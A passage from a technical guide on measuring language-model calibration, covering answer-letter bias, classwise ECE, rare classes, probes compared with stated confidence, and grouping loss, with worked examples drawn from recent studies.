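| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 0.97 / 0.00 | 0.33 / 0.03 |
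| Llama-3.1-8B, Ethics | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.42 / 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 0.26 / 0.06 | 0.04 / 0.46 |
| OLMo-2-7B, Ethics | 0.03 / 0.80 | 0.73 / 0.02 |
| OLMo-2-7B, XSTest | 0.09 / 0.16 | 0.05 / 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Ethics | 0.12 / 0.47 | 0.20 / 0.25 |

In four of the twelve cases, all with Gemma or OLMo, the swap changed the model's main error from flagging too much to flagging too little, or the reverse. Hu attributes this to a bias towards answer positions in those two models. Llama's main error stayed the same, but its false-alarm rates fell further than Gemma's, so much of its apparent tendency to over-flag was probably a bias towards A.

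A model's preference for one letter can change with the dataset and the wording of the instruction. OLMo leaned strongly towards B on Ethics, a set of moral judgements, but slightly towards A on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous and harmful ones that resemble them. Rephrasing the instruction without moving the letters cut Llama's false alarms on XSTest from 97 to 49 percent.

Asking each question in both orders separates the two effects. Let $L_A$ be the log-odds of "flag" when A means "flag", and $L_B$ the log-odds when B does. If the preference adds the same amount to A's log-odds in both orders,

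$$\text{content} = \frac{L_A+L_B}{2}, \qquad \text{preference for A} = \frac{L_A-L_B}{2}$$

If "flag" gets a probability of 0.9 as option A and 0.4 as option B, the content part is 0.90 in log-odds, or a probability of 0.71, and the preference for A is 1.30 in log-odds. With four options, a researcher can rotate the answers through all four positions, average each answer's log-probabilities and apply the softmax to the averages. Unlike Platt scaling, this requires no marked answers, but it takes four model runs per question instead of one.

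In content moderation, each answer letter stands for a real class, so a per-class curve reflects both a tendency to flag content and a preference for a letter. On most multiple-choice tests, the letters don't correspond to kinds of answers, so systematic differences between the four curves reflect a preference for letters or positions.

A quicker check than drawing four curves is to compare the mean probability of each letter with the share of questions for which that letter is correct. The two should match. If A is correct on 25 percent of 1,000 questions but has a mean probability of 0.34, the difference is about six standard errors. Once the researcher has checked for a preference for particular letters and removed it, they can reasonably pool the letters. Separate curves for each subject or type of question are then likely to be more informative than curves for each letter.

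### Classwise errors in four preference-tuned models

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of ECE for four preference-tuned models on a mixed set of four-option questions, including science and medical ones. The table shows the results before and after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on questions of the same kind.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Classwise ECE before | Classwise ECE after |
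|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.093 | 0.039 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.172 | 0.047 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.065 | 0.056 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.090 | 0.088 |

For a model that treats all four letters alike, the classwise ECE should be about half the ordinary ECE. Llama and Mistral fit this almost exactly before scaling, and a single temperature removed most of both kinds of error. Vicuna and OLMo had classwise errors higher than half their ordinary ECE, and scaling hardly reduced them. With 2,000 questions and ten bins, chance would give a calibrated model a classwise ECE of at most about 0.03, so OLMo's 0.088 is probably a real error that differs between letters.

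Jin and colleagues argue that miscalibration in such models is asymmetric across answer options, and that one number therefore can't correct it. Their method, CALM, retrains the model together with a separate multiplier and offset for every token in its vocabulary, and rewards less concentrated probabilities. They trained Mistral this way on general instructions and tested it on the multiple-choice questions. Its ECE was 0.082, compared with 0.314 for a version with one multiplier and one offset for all tokens, and its classwise ECE was 0.088, compared with 0.162.

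The comparison is weak evidence of asymmetry in Mistral. A single temperature fitted on similar questions gave lower errors than CALM at both levels and left accuracy unchanged, while CALM lowered accuracy from 59.8 to 51.6 percent. CALM's ECE for Mistral also varied greatly across three training runs, with a mean of 0.149 and a standard deviation of 0.121.

CALM has an advantage when no similar questions are available for fitting. A temperature fitted on the general instructions raised Llama's ECE from 0.178 to 0.251, while CALM lowered it to 0.105.

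OLMo is the better candidate for asymmetric errors, but CALM didn't reduce OLMo's classwise ECE (0.090 before and 0.091 after). The paper describes 0.091 as the best result for OLMo, although it reports a lower value, 0.081, for temperature scaling.

The paper also includes reliability diagrams described as classwise. Before correction, Mistral's bars are well below the diagonal at medium and high probabilities, and CALM brings them close to it. But each model has only one panel, and the appendix labels the diagrams "Total", so they seem to pool the four options. A pooled diagram can't test the claim of asymmetry because it can't show whether a model gives A too much probability and D too little. Separate curves for A, B, C and D would test the claim directly.

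### Many classes and rare classes

With many classes, most of the probabilities a model produces are close to zero. In a test of 1,000 items and 100 equally common classes, each class is the correct answer for only ten items. If a class's curve uses ten equal-count bins, about nine will contain only tiny probabilities, and the tenth will combine probabilities ranging from low to nearly 1.

Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01 or 0.001. This puts the bins where the model gave the class a real chance, but it also leaves out the cases where the model gave the true class almost no probability, which are its worst mistakes. A report that uses a threshold should therefore give the share of items whose true class had a probability below it.

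For rare classes, the number of items that belong to the class matters more than the size of the test. If only 20 of 1,000 items belong to a class, there is too little data for a detailed curve, but enough to compare the predicted and actual totals. Suppose the model's probabilities for the class add up to 35. For a calibrated model, the number of true cases would vary around 35 with a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{35}$, or 5.9. A count of 20 is at least 2.5 standard deviations too low, which is fairly good evidence that the model gives the class too much probability.

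Errors that are large relative to a rare class's frequency barely affect the classwise ECE. If a model assigns a class a probability of 3 percent on every item and the class is correct for 1 percent of them, the gap is only 0.02, although the model has overestimated the class's frequency threefold. Plotting a rare class's curve on log-odds axes makes these errors visible.

Conformal prediction needs a minimum number of examples too. With $m$ held-out examples of a class, the smallest possible value of $p(y)$ is $1/(m+1)$. At an error rate of 0.05, the method can't exclude a label until it has at least 19 examples of that class.

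When there are too few examples, it is often best to merge related classes. The merged class's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities, and the merged class is correct whenever any member is. A model that is calibrated on the whole probability vector stays calibrated after any merger, so a clear gap between the merged curve and the diagonal is evidence of a real fault. A merged curve on the diagonal is weaker evidence of calibration, because errors in the member classes may have cancelled out.

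## Comparing internal scores with what the model says

A model might say it is 90 percent sure of an answer while a probe on its activations gives that answer a confidence score of 0.6. If the probe's scores match the model's accuracy better over many answers, the model may hold information about its mistakes that it doesn't report. But the probe may match better simply because researchers trained it on answers labeled correct or incorrect.

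### Putting two scores on one diagram

1. Divide the questions at random into three parts: one for training the probe, one for recalibrating the scores and one for testing. Keep all the answers to a question in the same part.
2. Have the model answer each question, then ask for its confidence in a separate step, so that the request can't change the answer.
3. Mark each answer once and use that mark for every score. Leave out answers that lack any of the scores, and report how many there were.
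4. For the test questions, draw one curve per score on the same diagram, with the same binning method and a histogram for each score underneath.
5. Calculate the ECE, Brier score and AUROC of each score.
6. Fit the same recalibration method, such as Platt scaling, to each score on the second part. Apply it to the test questions and calculate the three measures again.
7. Draw test questions at random with replacement and calculate the difference between the two scores on each measure. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the differences is the interval.

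The interval should be for the difference, because two separate intervals can overlap even when one score is clearly better. Both scores face the same hard questions and the same lucky guesses, so their results tend to rise and fall together. The standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two results across repeated samples. Suppose two AUROCs each have a standard error of 0.02 and $r$ is 0.8. The standard error of their difference is then 0.013, and a difference of 0.03 is fairly strong evidence. If the two scores came from different questions, $r$ would be zero, the standard error would be 0.028 and the same difference could easily be chance.

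Stated confidences of 0 and 100 percent have infinite log-odds, so a researcher has to move them slightly inwards, for example to 1 and 99 percent, before Platt scaling.

### Why a trained probe starts ahead

Training a probe usually means minimising the log loss on marked answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i\log c_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-c_i)\bigr], \qquad c_i=\sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}_i+b)$$

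At the minimum, the derivative with respect to the constant $b$ is zero:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial b}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)=0$$

The middle expression is the signed gap. A fully trained probe therefore has a signed gap of zero on its training questions, whatever the activations contain, and a small gap on similar test questions. The model's stated confidence usually has not been adjusted in this way to match its accuracy on the test.

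For example, if all the weights $\mathbf{w}$ are zero, the probe ignores the activations and gives every answer the same score, the model's average accuracy. Like the constant scores described earlier, these scores have an ECE close to zero, so a low ECE is no evidence that a probe has detected any information in the activations.

Recalibrating both scores on the same marked answers removes most of the advantage the probe gets from being trained on marked answers. If the probe's lead in ECE then disappears, the stated confidence was only badly scaled. A lead in AUROC, or in the Brier score after recalibration, suggests that the probe is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe still keeps some advantage, because it may fit thousands of parameters while Platt scaling fits two, and the extra parameters can improve its ranking.

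### Forecasts of news events

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) plotted a probe's scores and the model's stated confidence on one reliability diagram. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained further for forecasting. It answered questions about news events, such as where a court hearing would take place, usually with several news articles in the prompt. After reasoning, it wrote a short answer and a probability that the answer was correct. The researchers told it in the prompt that a Brier penalty would apply. Another language model graded the answers.

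The probe used activations from layer 21, taken over the prompt and the reasoning, and summarised them as

$$\phi(\mathbf{X})=\frac{1}{N}(\mathbf{X}\mathbf{L})^\top(\mathbf{X}\mathbf{R})$$

Here $\mathbf{X}$ has one row of activations for each of the $N$ tokens. The matrices $\mathbf{L}$ and $\mathbf{R}$, learned in training, reduce each row to 64 numbers. The result is a 64-by-64 table of how these numbers vary together across the text. A linear classifier turns this table into a probability.

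The main test had 302 questions, with ten answers each. Two other sets, on sports and on news from Al Jazeera, differed from the training questions in theme and format.

| Measure | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, main test | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| AUROC, main test | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| ECE, sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| ECE, Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |

On the main test, the probe's curve followed the diagonal. The stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 0.5 but overconfident above it. Answers with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right 70 percent of the time, and those with 0.75 were right only 44 percent of the time.

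The two AUROCs are nearly equal, so the probe's lead on this test is in calibration, where training on marks helps most. Sarfati and colleagues compared the raw scores. Recalibrating the stated confidence with isotonic regression could probably close much of the gap, since it already ranked answers as well as the probe did. Platt scaling might fit less well, because a Platt curve through the two overconfident points above would lower a stated 0.3 to 0.16, although scores that low needed almost no correction.

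The probe's lead in ECE on the sports and Al Jazeera questions shows that its calibration carried over to new material to some extent. On the Al Jazeera questions, the AUROC of stated confidence also fell to 0.587, not far above chance. However, the researchers tried 756 combinations of layer, probe design and reading position, and apparently chose among them using the main test's answers, so the probe's results on that test may be slightly inflated.

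Results from two other models give better evidence of a difference in separation. For GLM-4.5-Air, the AUROC was 0.783 for the probe and 0.691 for stated confidence. The model's reasoning for some answers contained a stated probability, which the probe could have picked up. When those answers were excluded, the probe's AUROC was still higher by 0.110, with an interval from 0.069 to 0.149. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the AUROCs were 0.768 and 0.669, but the reasoning often contained a draft of the answer. On the 423 answers where it didn't, the difference was 0.055 and the interval included zero.

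In the same paper, the researchers compared probes with recalibrated scores on competition mathematics, training the probes on easier problems and testing them on 580 answers to harder ones. For ordinary Qwen3-8B, the probe had a lower ECE than recalibrated token probabilities (0.083 compared with 0.270). For a version trained to state calibrated confidence, recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 compared with 0.143). (The paper's table gives this difference as 0.040, but the two figures differ by 0.018.) The probe was still better at ranking this version's answers, with an AUROC of 0.929 compared with 0.865 for token probability, the best of the other scores.

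### Six scores before and after Platt scaling

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied when a human judgement should replace a model's on safety tasks, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. This requires a confidence score that shows where the model is likely to be wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B, they compared two probes with four scores based on the model's outputs. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network, and both used activations from the middle of the model at the last token of the answer.

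| Score | ECE: raw | ECE: after Platt | Brier: raw | Brier: after Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Entropy of the answers | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |
| "Computed confidence" | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.255 | 0.187 |
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |

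Before Platt scaling, the neural-network probe had the lowest ECE, and stated confidence had a much higher one. After scaling, stated confidence had a lower ECE than either probe. Entropy improved most, probably because it is high when the model's answers disagree, so a high raw score indicates low confidence. Platt scaling can correct this with a negative multiplier.

The linear probe compares better on Brier score, where it had the lowest value both before and after scaling. After scaling, it led stated confidence by 0.014. Its remaining calibration error was larger than that of stated confidence, so its lead in resolution may have been closer to 0.02. Its lead over "computed confidence" was only 0.003, which is weak evidence without intervals for these differences. The neural-network probe ended up with about the same score as agreement among samples.

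A low ECE after Platt scaling can be misleading if it is pooled across datasets, because overconfidence on one dataset can cancel underconfidence on another. Shi and colleagues found this pattern in the built-in scores of three commercial models. Platt scaling reduced pooled ECE to between 0.04 and 0.09, but ECE within datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. They conclude that pooled ECE after Platt scaling mostly measures the fit of the scaling.

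Pooling datasets also inflates AUROC, because a score can separate right from wrong answers partly by reflecting which dataset each question came from. Shi and colleagues tested another trained estimator, which scored the model's answers after reading its reasoning, by calculating AUROC within each dataset and averaging the results. The average was 0.728, compared with 0.698 for agreement among five samples, and the interval for the difference included zero. The trained estimator had a much lower ECE, 0.093 compared with 0.181, but the two methods had not been given equal recalibration.

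### Controls for a probe

Recalibration can't show what a probe learned to recognise. Suppose a model is right on 90 percent of easy questions and 50 percent of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of each. A probe that recognises only the type of question scores every answer to an easy question 0.9 and every answer to a hard one 0.5. Its curve lies exactly on the diagonal and its AUROC is 0.74, about the same as the forecasting probe's. Yet if the model answers one hard question ten times, all ten answers get 0.5, so the scores can't be used to tell which are right.

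Several simple features can produce a result like this:

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Long answers are wrong more often | Add answer length to the baseline, or read the same number of tokens from every answer |
| Hard questions produce more wrong answers | Add measures of difficulty, and compare right and wrong answers to the same question |
| The model's token probabilities already separate right from wrong | Add the mean and minimum log-probability of the tokens |
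| The visible text gives the result away | Train a text classifier on the same words and marks |
| The test setup leaks the marks | Retrain the probe on shuffled marks, which should give an AUROC near 0.5 |

The useful figure is how much the probe adds to a baseline. To measure it, a researcher trains one classifier on the baseline features and another on those features plus the probe's score, then compares their AUROCs on test questions.

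A comparison within questions is stricter. It uses only pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sum_q\sum_{i\in R_q}\sum_{j\in W_q}\bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\bigr)}{\sum_q|R_q|\,|W_q|}$$

Here $R_q$ and $W_q$ are the right and wrong answers to question $q$. The probe in the example scores 0.5 because every pair is a tie. This test needs several samples per question, and questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong contribute nothing.

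### A looped model on logic questions

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) applied these controls to Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. Each question gave a few facts and rules, and the model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe used activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning. Kirin excluded responses that had already stated an answer by that point.

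This restriction came from a problem in earlier versions of the test, which cut each response at its final-answer line. In one set of questions, 56 percent of the responses stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. On GSM8K, the earlier test sometimes cut a response where the correct number first appeared, so the length of the text could also depend on whether the model had found the answer.

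The table shows how much the activations added to different baselines.

| Test | Baseline AUROC | Activations alone | Both | Increase (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First logic set, token probability | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Second logic set, token probability | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Second logic set, token probability and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
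| GSM8K, token probability and problem features | 0.620 | 0.632 | 0.678 | 0.059 (−0.039 to 0.156) |

The question features included the length of the prompt, the number of steps in the proof and which option was correct. With them in the baseline, the increase on the second logic set fell by about two thirds, and its interval included zero. Part of that fall may come from a change in method. For the first two rows, Kirin compressed 24,576 activation values and a few baseline features together, which gave the baseline features almost no weight. For the later rows, Kirin compressed only the activations and then added the other features.

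In 73 same-question pairs of right and wrong answers from the second logic set, the probe scored the right answer higher 74 percent of the time (interval 64 to 83 percent), compared with 52 percent for the baseline. Difficulty can't explain this result, but a word-frequency classifier did equally well, at 75 percent. The signal seems to involve how early the answer appears in the response. Wrong answers usually came earlier than right ones, and when they didn't, the probe did little better than chance.

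The result may not generalize. The probe ranked 53 percent of pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57 percent on a related Ouro model, and both intervals included chance.

### Failures in long mathematical reasoning

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. Before evaluating their probes, they decided that a probe would count as using information in the activations only if its AUROC was at least 0.05 higher than that of the best baseline that didn't use activations. Their strongest baseline used eleven features of the text, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked, the position of the answer and sentence length.

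The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for the text features. Both differences were clearly above zero, and adding the probe's score to the text features improved on the text features alone. The activations therefore added some information beyond the text features, but less than the researchers had required.

They then asked which wrong responses the probe missed. They restarted the model from various points in each wrong response and counted how often it reached the correct answer. In some responses, the model could recover from any point they tested. In others, it could recover until a fatal step, after which recovery was almost impossible. For the larger model, the probe gave a score of at least 0.5 to 47 percent of the recoverable responses but to 81 percent of those with a fatal step. The probe was well calibrated overall because wrong responses were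 a minority of the test.

A probe trained on the success rates of the restarts, instead of only the final marks, reversed this order. It tended to give lower scores to failures with a fatal step than to recoverable ones. Both probes used activations from the same layers, but Subhnil and colleagues note that the probes also differed in design and training schedule, so the labels alone may not explain the reversal. A probe's score depends on how researchers trained it, so it isn't necessarily the model's own confidence.

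Answer length was an even harder baseline to beat for finding the fatal step. In all ten runs on the smaller model, a rule that guessed a late step based on the number of steps in the response did at least as well as a probe trained to find the fatal step.

### Two explanations for the gap

Researchers commonly interpret a gap between a probe and stated confidence as a sign that the model holds information it doesn't report. Sarfati and colleagues, for example, describe overconfidence as "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". Kale takes the same view of five open models. After the models had answered, the best probes had AUROCs 0.10 higher than stated confidence on factual questions, 0.07 higher on mathematics and 0.15 higher on logic. Platt scaling couldn't produce these gains, so they are better evidence for this view than the accompanying reductions in ECE.

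The rival explanation is that the probe learned, from its marked training answers, which questions the model tends to get wrong. The forecasting results fit this explanation well. Probes that used only activations from the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76, the same as the main probe's. All ten answers to a question share these activations, so such a probe can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The forecasting model was also right 86 to 94 percent of the time when the news articles in the prompt contained the answer, and 26 to 33 percent when they didn't. A probe could therefore separate many right answers from wrong ones by detecting whether the articles contained the answer.

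Stated confidence may depend on the question in the same way. A larger version of the forecasting model stated nearly the same confidence whether or not it reasoned first. Across questions, its average stated confidence with reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its average without reasoning. The internal score and stated confidence may therefore be similar judgements of the question, with one better scaled than the other.

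Sarfati and colleagues removed a news article from the prompt or inserted a false one in 1,792 cases, and recorded how the probe's score and the model's stated confidence changed. The two moved in the same direction 84 percent of the time. The question stayed the same, so the probe is unlikely to have learned only to recognise topics. But removing an article can also make a question harder, and agreement between the scores doesn't show that the probe's score contained information missing from the stated confidence.

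Recognising hard questions is useful, and it could still be knowledge about the model itself if the questions are hard for that model in particular. One way to check is to train a second probe on another model's activations for the same questions, labelled by whether the first model answered correctly. If this probe predicts the first model's mistakes as well as the original probe does, the information is probably about the questions in general.

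To show that a model has unreported information about individual answers, an internal score would have to predict which answers to the same question are correct better than both recalibrated stated confidence and a text classifier trained on the same marks. None of these studies reports all of these results. In the GLM-4.5-Air result, the internal score clearly beats stated confidence, but the comparison is across questions. Kirin's logic result holds within questions, but predictions from the visible text were just as good.

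Interventions can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Zhao and colleagues, in the work on inflated confidence described earlier, changed a model's stated confidence by editing a few of its components. A similar experiment could shift activations along the probe's direction and then prompt the model for its confidence. If the stated confidence changes with the probe's score, the model uses that information when it reports its confidence. If the stated confidence stays the same even under large shifts, while the probe still separates right from wrong answers to the same question, the information is probably present in the model but missing from its report.

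## What the plots can and cannot show about a model's knowledge

A reliability diagram on the diagonal shows only that, on one test, the share of right answers at each level of confidence matched that level. People often take it as evidence that a model knows when it is right, but claims about a single answer or about why the model behaves as it does rest on assumptions that the plots don't test. Some of these assumptions have failed in recent experiments.

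### What a score of 0.8 means for one answer

Suppose the bin at 0.8 holds 200 answers, half to history questions and half to chemistry questions. The model got all 100 history answers right but only 60 of the chemistry answers. Accuracy in the bin is 160 out of 200, or 0.8, so the point is on the diagonal. But the model is underconfident on history and overconfident on chemistry, where 40% of its answers are wrong instead of the 20% that a confidence of 0.8 implies.

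Statisticians call this fault grouping loss. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, show where it fits into the Brier score. Let $c$ be an answer's score, $y$ its mark, $a$ the accuracy among all answers with that score, and $q$ the probability that this particular answer is right, given everything about the question. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c-y)^2\bigr]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c-a)^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a-q)^2\bigr]}_{\text{grouping loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[q(1-q)\bigr]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

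The last two terms add up to the outcome variance minus the resolution, both described earlier. In the history and chemistry bin, the calibration term is zero. If an answer's chance of being right depends only on its subject, the grouping loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The irreducible loss is the average of 0 for history and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for chemistry, or 0.12, which brings the total to 0.16. A bin in which every answer had an 80 percent chance of being right would have the same Brier score, and its point would be in the same place on the diagram.

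The value of $q$ depends on what "everything about the question" includes. If a model always gives its top-ranked answer to a factual question, that answer is either right or wrong, so $q$ is 0 or 1 and the whole 0.16 is grouping loss. The practical question is whether anyone could have divided the bin into groups with higher and lower accuracy without knowing which answers were correct.

### Estimating grouping loss

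Perez-Lebel and his co-authors estimate grouping loss as follows:

1. Sort the answers into confidence bins and divide each bin at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit a decision tree, which divides the answers into regions by a series of yes-or-no tests on their features. The tree looks for regions that differ as much as possible in accuracy.
3. On the second half, calculate the accuracy in each region. Fresh answers are necessary because the tree will also have found differences that were only chance.
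4. Average the squared differences between the regions' accuracies and the accuracy of the whole bin.
5. Subtract the amounts that noise and the width of the bin contribute.

The features were activations from the network's second-to-last layer, so the procedure is white-box. A researcher could also use labels such as the subject of each question.

For a bin with $n$ answers, accuracy $a$, and regions with $n_j$ answers and accuracy $a_j$, the estimate after the correction for noise is

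$$\sum_j\frac{n_j}{n}(a_j-a)^2-\left[\sum_j\frac{n_j}{n}\,\frac{a_j(1-a_j)}{n_j-1}-\frac{a(1-a)}{n-1}\right]$$

With 100 history and 100 chemistry answers, the first sum is 0.04 and the correction is only 0.0004. The correction matters more when the regions are small. If all 200 answers had the same 80 percent probability of being right and the tree divided them into 20 regions of ten, chance alone would produce an apparent grouping loss of about 0.015.

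Wide bins also inflate the estimate. If a bin contains equal numbers of answers scored 0.7 and 0.9, and both scores are perfectly calibrated, the two halves differ in accuracy and add 0.01 to the estimate. The model already gives these answers different scores, so that 0.01 isn't grouping loss. To remove it, the researchers fit a smooth reliability curve and subtract the curve's variance within each bin. The result is a lower bound, because a region can still mix easy and hard answers.

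A grouping diagram adds the regions to the reliability diagram. In the example, it would have points at (0.8, 1.0) and (0.8, 0.6), above and below the bin's point at (0.8, 0.8). Lane notes that the diagram needs the features as well as the scores, and the features aren't released for some models.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of objects, most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss. Isotonic regression brought the curve of one of them, ConvNeXt Tiny, to the diagonal, but the classifier was still strongly overconfident on one group of images and underconfident on another. This is expected because a correction based only on the score must give the same new score to every answer that had the same old one. On ordinary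 ImageNet photographs, the classifiers had little or no grouping loss.

They found the same pattern in BART, a language model they had trained to recognise five of the ten topics in a set of questions from Yahoo Answers. They detected grouping loss on the five unfamiliar topics but not on the familiar ones. The method gives only a lower bound, so the familiar topics could still have had some grouping loss.

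### Calibration within subgroups

One remedy is to require calibration within subgroups as well as overall. Drawing a separate curve for each subject would show the fault in the history and chemistry bin. A stricter standard, called multicalibration, requires calibration in every subgroup that an efficient procedure could identify, including overlapping ones such as "short questions" and "questions about dates".

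Both need a lot of data. With 20 subjects, ten bins per subject and 50 answers per bin, a researcher would have to mark 10,000 answers, and a point at 0.8 would still have a 95 percent margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

The same fault can also occur within a subgroup. The 60 percent accuracy on chemistry might be 90 percent on inorganic chemistry and 30 percent on organic. Perez-Lebel and colleagues cite proofs that, in general, no method can guarantee a correct probability for each individual case.

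If a model's scores are calibrated on a test, about 80 percent of its answers with a score of 0.8 should be right on similar questions. That is enough to decide how many answers to check. For someone relying on a single chemistry answer, the accuracy of chemistry answers with that score is better evidence than the curve for all subjects combined.

### Hesitant errors and firmly held errors

A score can separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well and still miss the errors that matter most. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, found this when they trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy.

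The multiple-choice questions covered science (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedMCQA) and generated arithmetic problems such as 48213 × 87. The researchers made four-option and ten-option versions of the science and arithmetic sets, for five datasets in all. Models answered without writing out any reasoning. The target was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option, which the researchers call its accuracy on that question. They trained a probe on the final layer together with small add-on weights inside the model, so the result is not a pure probe. The trained version estimated the original model's accuracy before any answer was given, and could no longer answer questions itself.

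Each topic was entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. For example, the medical test questions covered ophthalmology, physiology and skin, and none of the training questions did.

Before training, models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test questions. After training, the probe's correlation was 0.73, and the probe outperformed stated confidence for every model and dataset. Training may not account for the whole increase, because the measure of confidence also changed from a written percentage to a probe's output.

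The researchers then asked what the trained score was tracking. For each question, they measured how concentrated the model's probabilities were:

$$\text{concentration}=1-\frac{H}{\log M},\qquad H=-\sum_{k=1}^{M}p_k\log p_k$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of their probabilities. Concentration is 0 when all the options are equally probable and 1 when one option has a probability of 1. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Concentration is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is correct. Accuracy, as the paper defines it, is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it is not.

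One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, gave clearly different results on two of the tests:

| Test questions | Correlation of score with accuracy | Correlation of score with concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, four options | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, four options | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On medical questions, the score followed concentration more closely than accuracy, although it was trained to predict accuracy. It was high for many questions on which the model consistently chose the same wrong answer. It also never fell below 0.25, the accuracy expected from random guessing, even though the model was less accurate than that on many questions.

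On arithmetic, the score followed accuracy almost perfectly, so it must have been low for most firmly held errors. This is probably because the test questions resembled the training questions. The test set consisted of easy multiplications, and the training set included harder multiplications as well as easy additions and subtractions.

Testing every trained model on all five datasets supported this explanation. Scores from models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but concentration on science and medicine questions. Scores from models trained on science or medicine tracked concentration on all five datasets. For individual questions, the score moved from accuracy towards concentration as the distance from the most similar training questions grew (correlation 0.49).

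On science and medicine, the score tracked concentration early in training. Later in training, it tracked accuracy on the individual training questions, but this did not carry over to the test topics.

A probe on the final layer might have been reading the option probabilities, which the model computes from that layer. To check, the researchers retrained everything with the probe in the middle of the network. The score's average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, and on arithmetic the score now tracked accuracy only slightly better than it tracked concentration. But on science and medicine it still tracked concentration, so the probe doesn't need to read the final layer to do that.

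Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and that the two may then look the same internally. In the arithmetic results, however, the models did learn to recognise firmly held errors when training included similar questions. The study covers only small models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning, and correlations don't show whether a score is calibrated.

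A reliability diagram and AUROC can both miss this fault. Suppose a model answers 300 questions hesitantly and 700 firmly, and gets 100 of the hesitant answers and 600 of the firm ones right. A score of 0.33 for every hesitant answer and 0.86 for every firm one would be calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.76. Yet 100 of the 300 errors would have the same high score as the 600 correct firm answers.

To check for this, a researcher can calculate the AUROC using only answers with an option probability above, say, 0.95. A value near 0.5 means that the score doesn't distinguish confident errors from confident correct answers. The score may still detect hesitation well, which is useful because models are often wrong when they hesitate. The work on meaning probabilities found that, in base models, the concentration of answers on one meaning even matches accuracy fairly well.

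### New subjects, harder questions and other prompts

A reliability curve can move even if nothing about the model changes. If a bin mixes several groups of answers, its accuracy is

$$a(c)=\sum_g \pi_g(c)\,a_g(c)$$

where $\pi_g(c)$ is the share of answers with score $c$ that belong to group $g$, and $a_g(c)$ is their accuracy. In the history and chemistry bin, accuracy is 0.80 with equal numbers of both subjects, 0.68 if 80 percent of the answers are about chemistry and 0.60 if all of them are. The curve is safe from a change in the mix only if accuracy at each score is the same in every group. A grouping diagram is therefore also a warning about how far the curve might move elsewhere.

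New subjects can also change the accuracy within a group or add groups that weren't in the test. Results from Yax and colleagues suggest that a trained score is especially vulnerable, because the part that tracks accuracy weakens on questions unlike those in training, while the part that tracks concentration remains. The score would then be too high where the new subject has many popular misconceptions.

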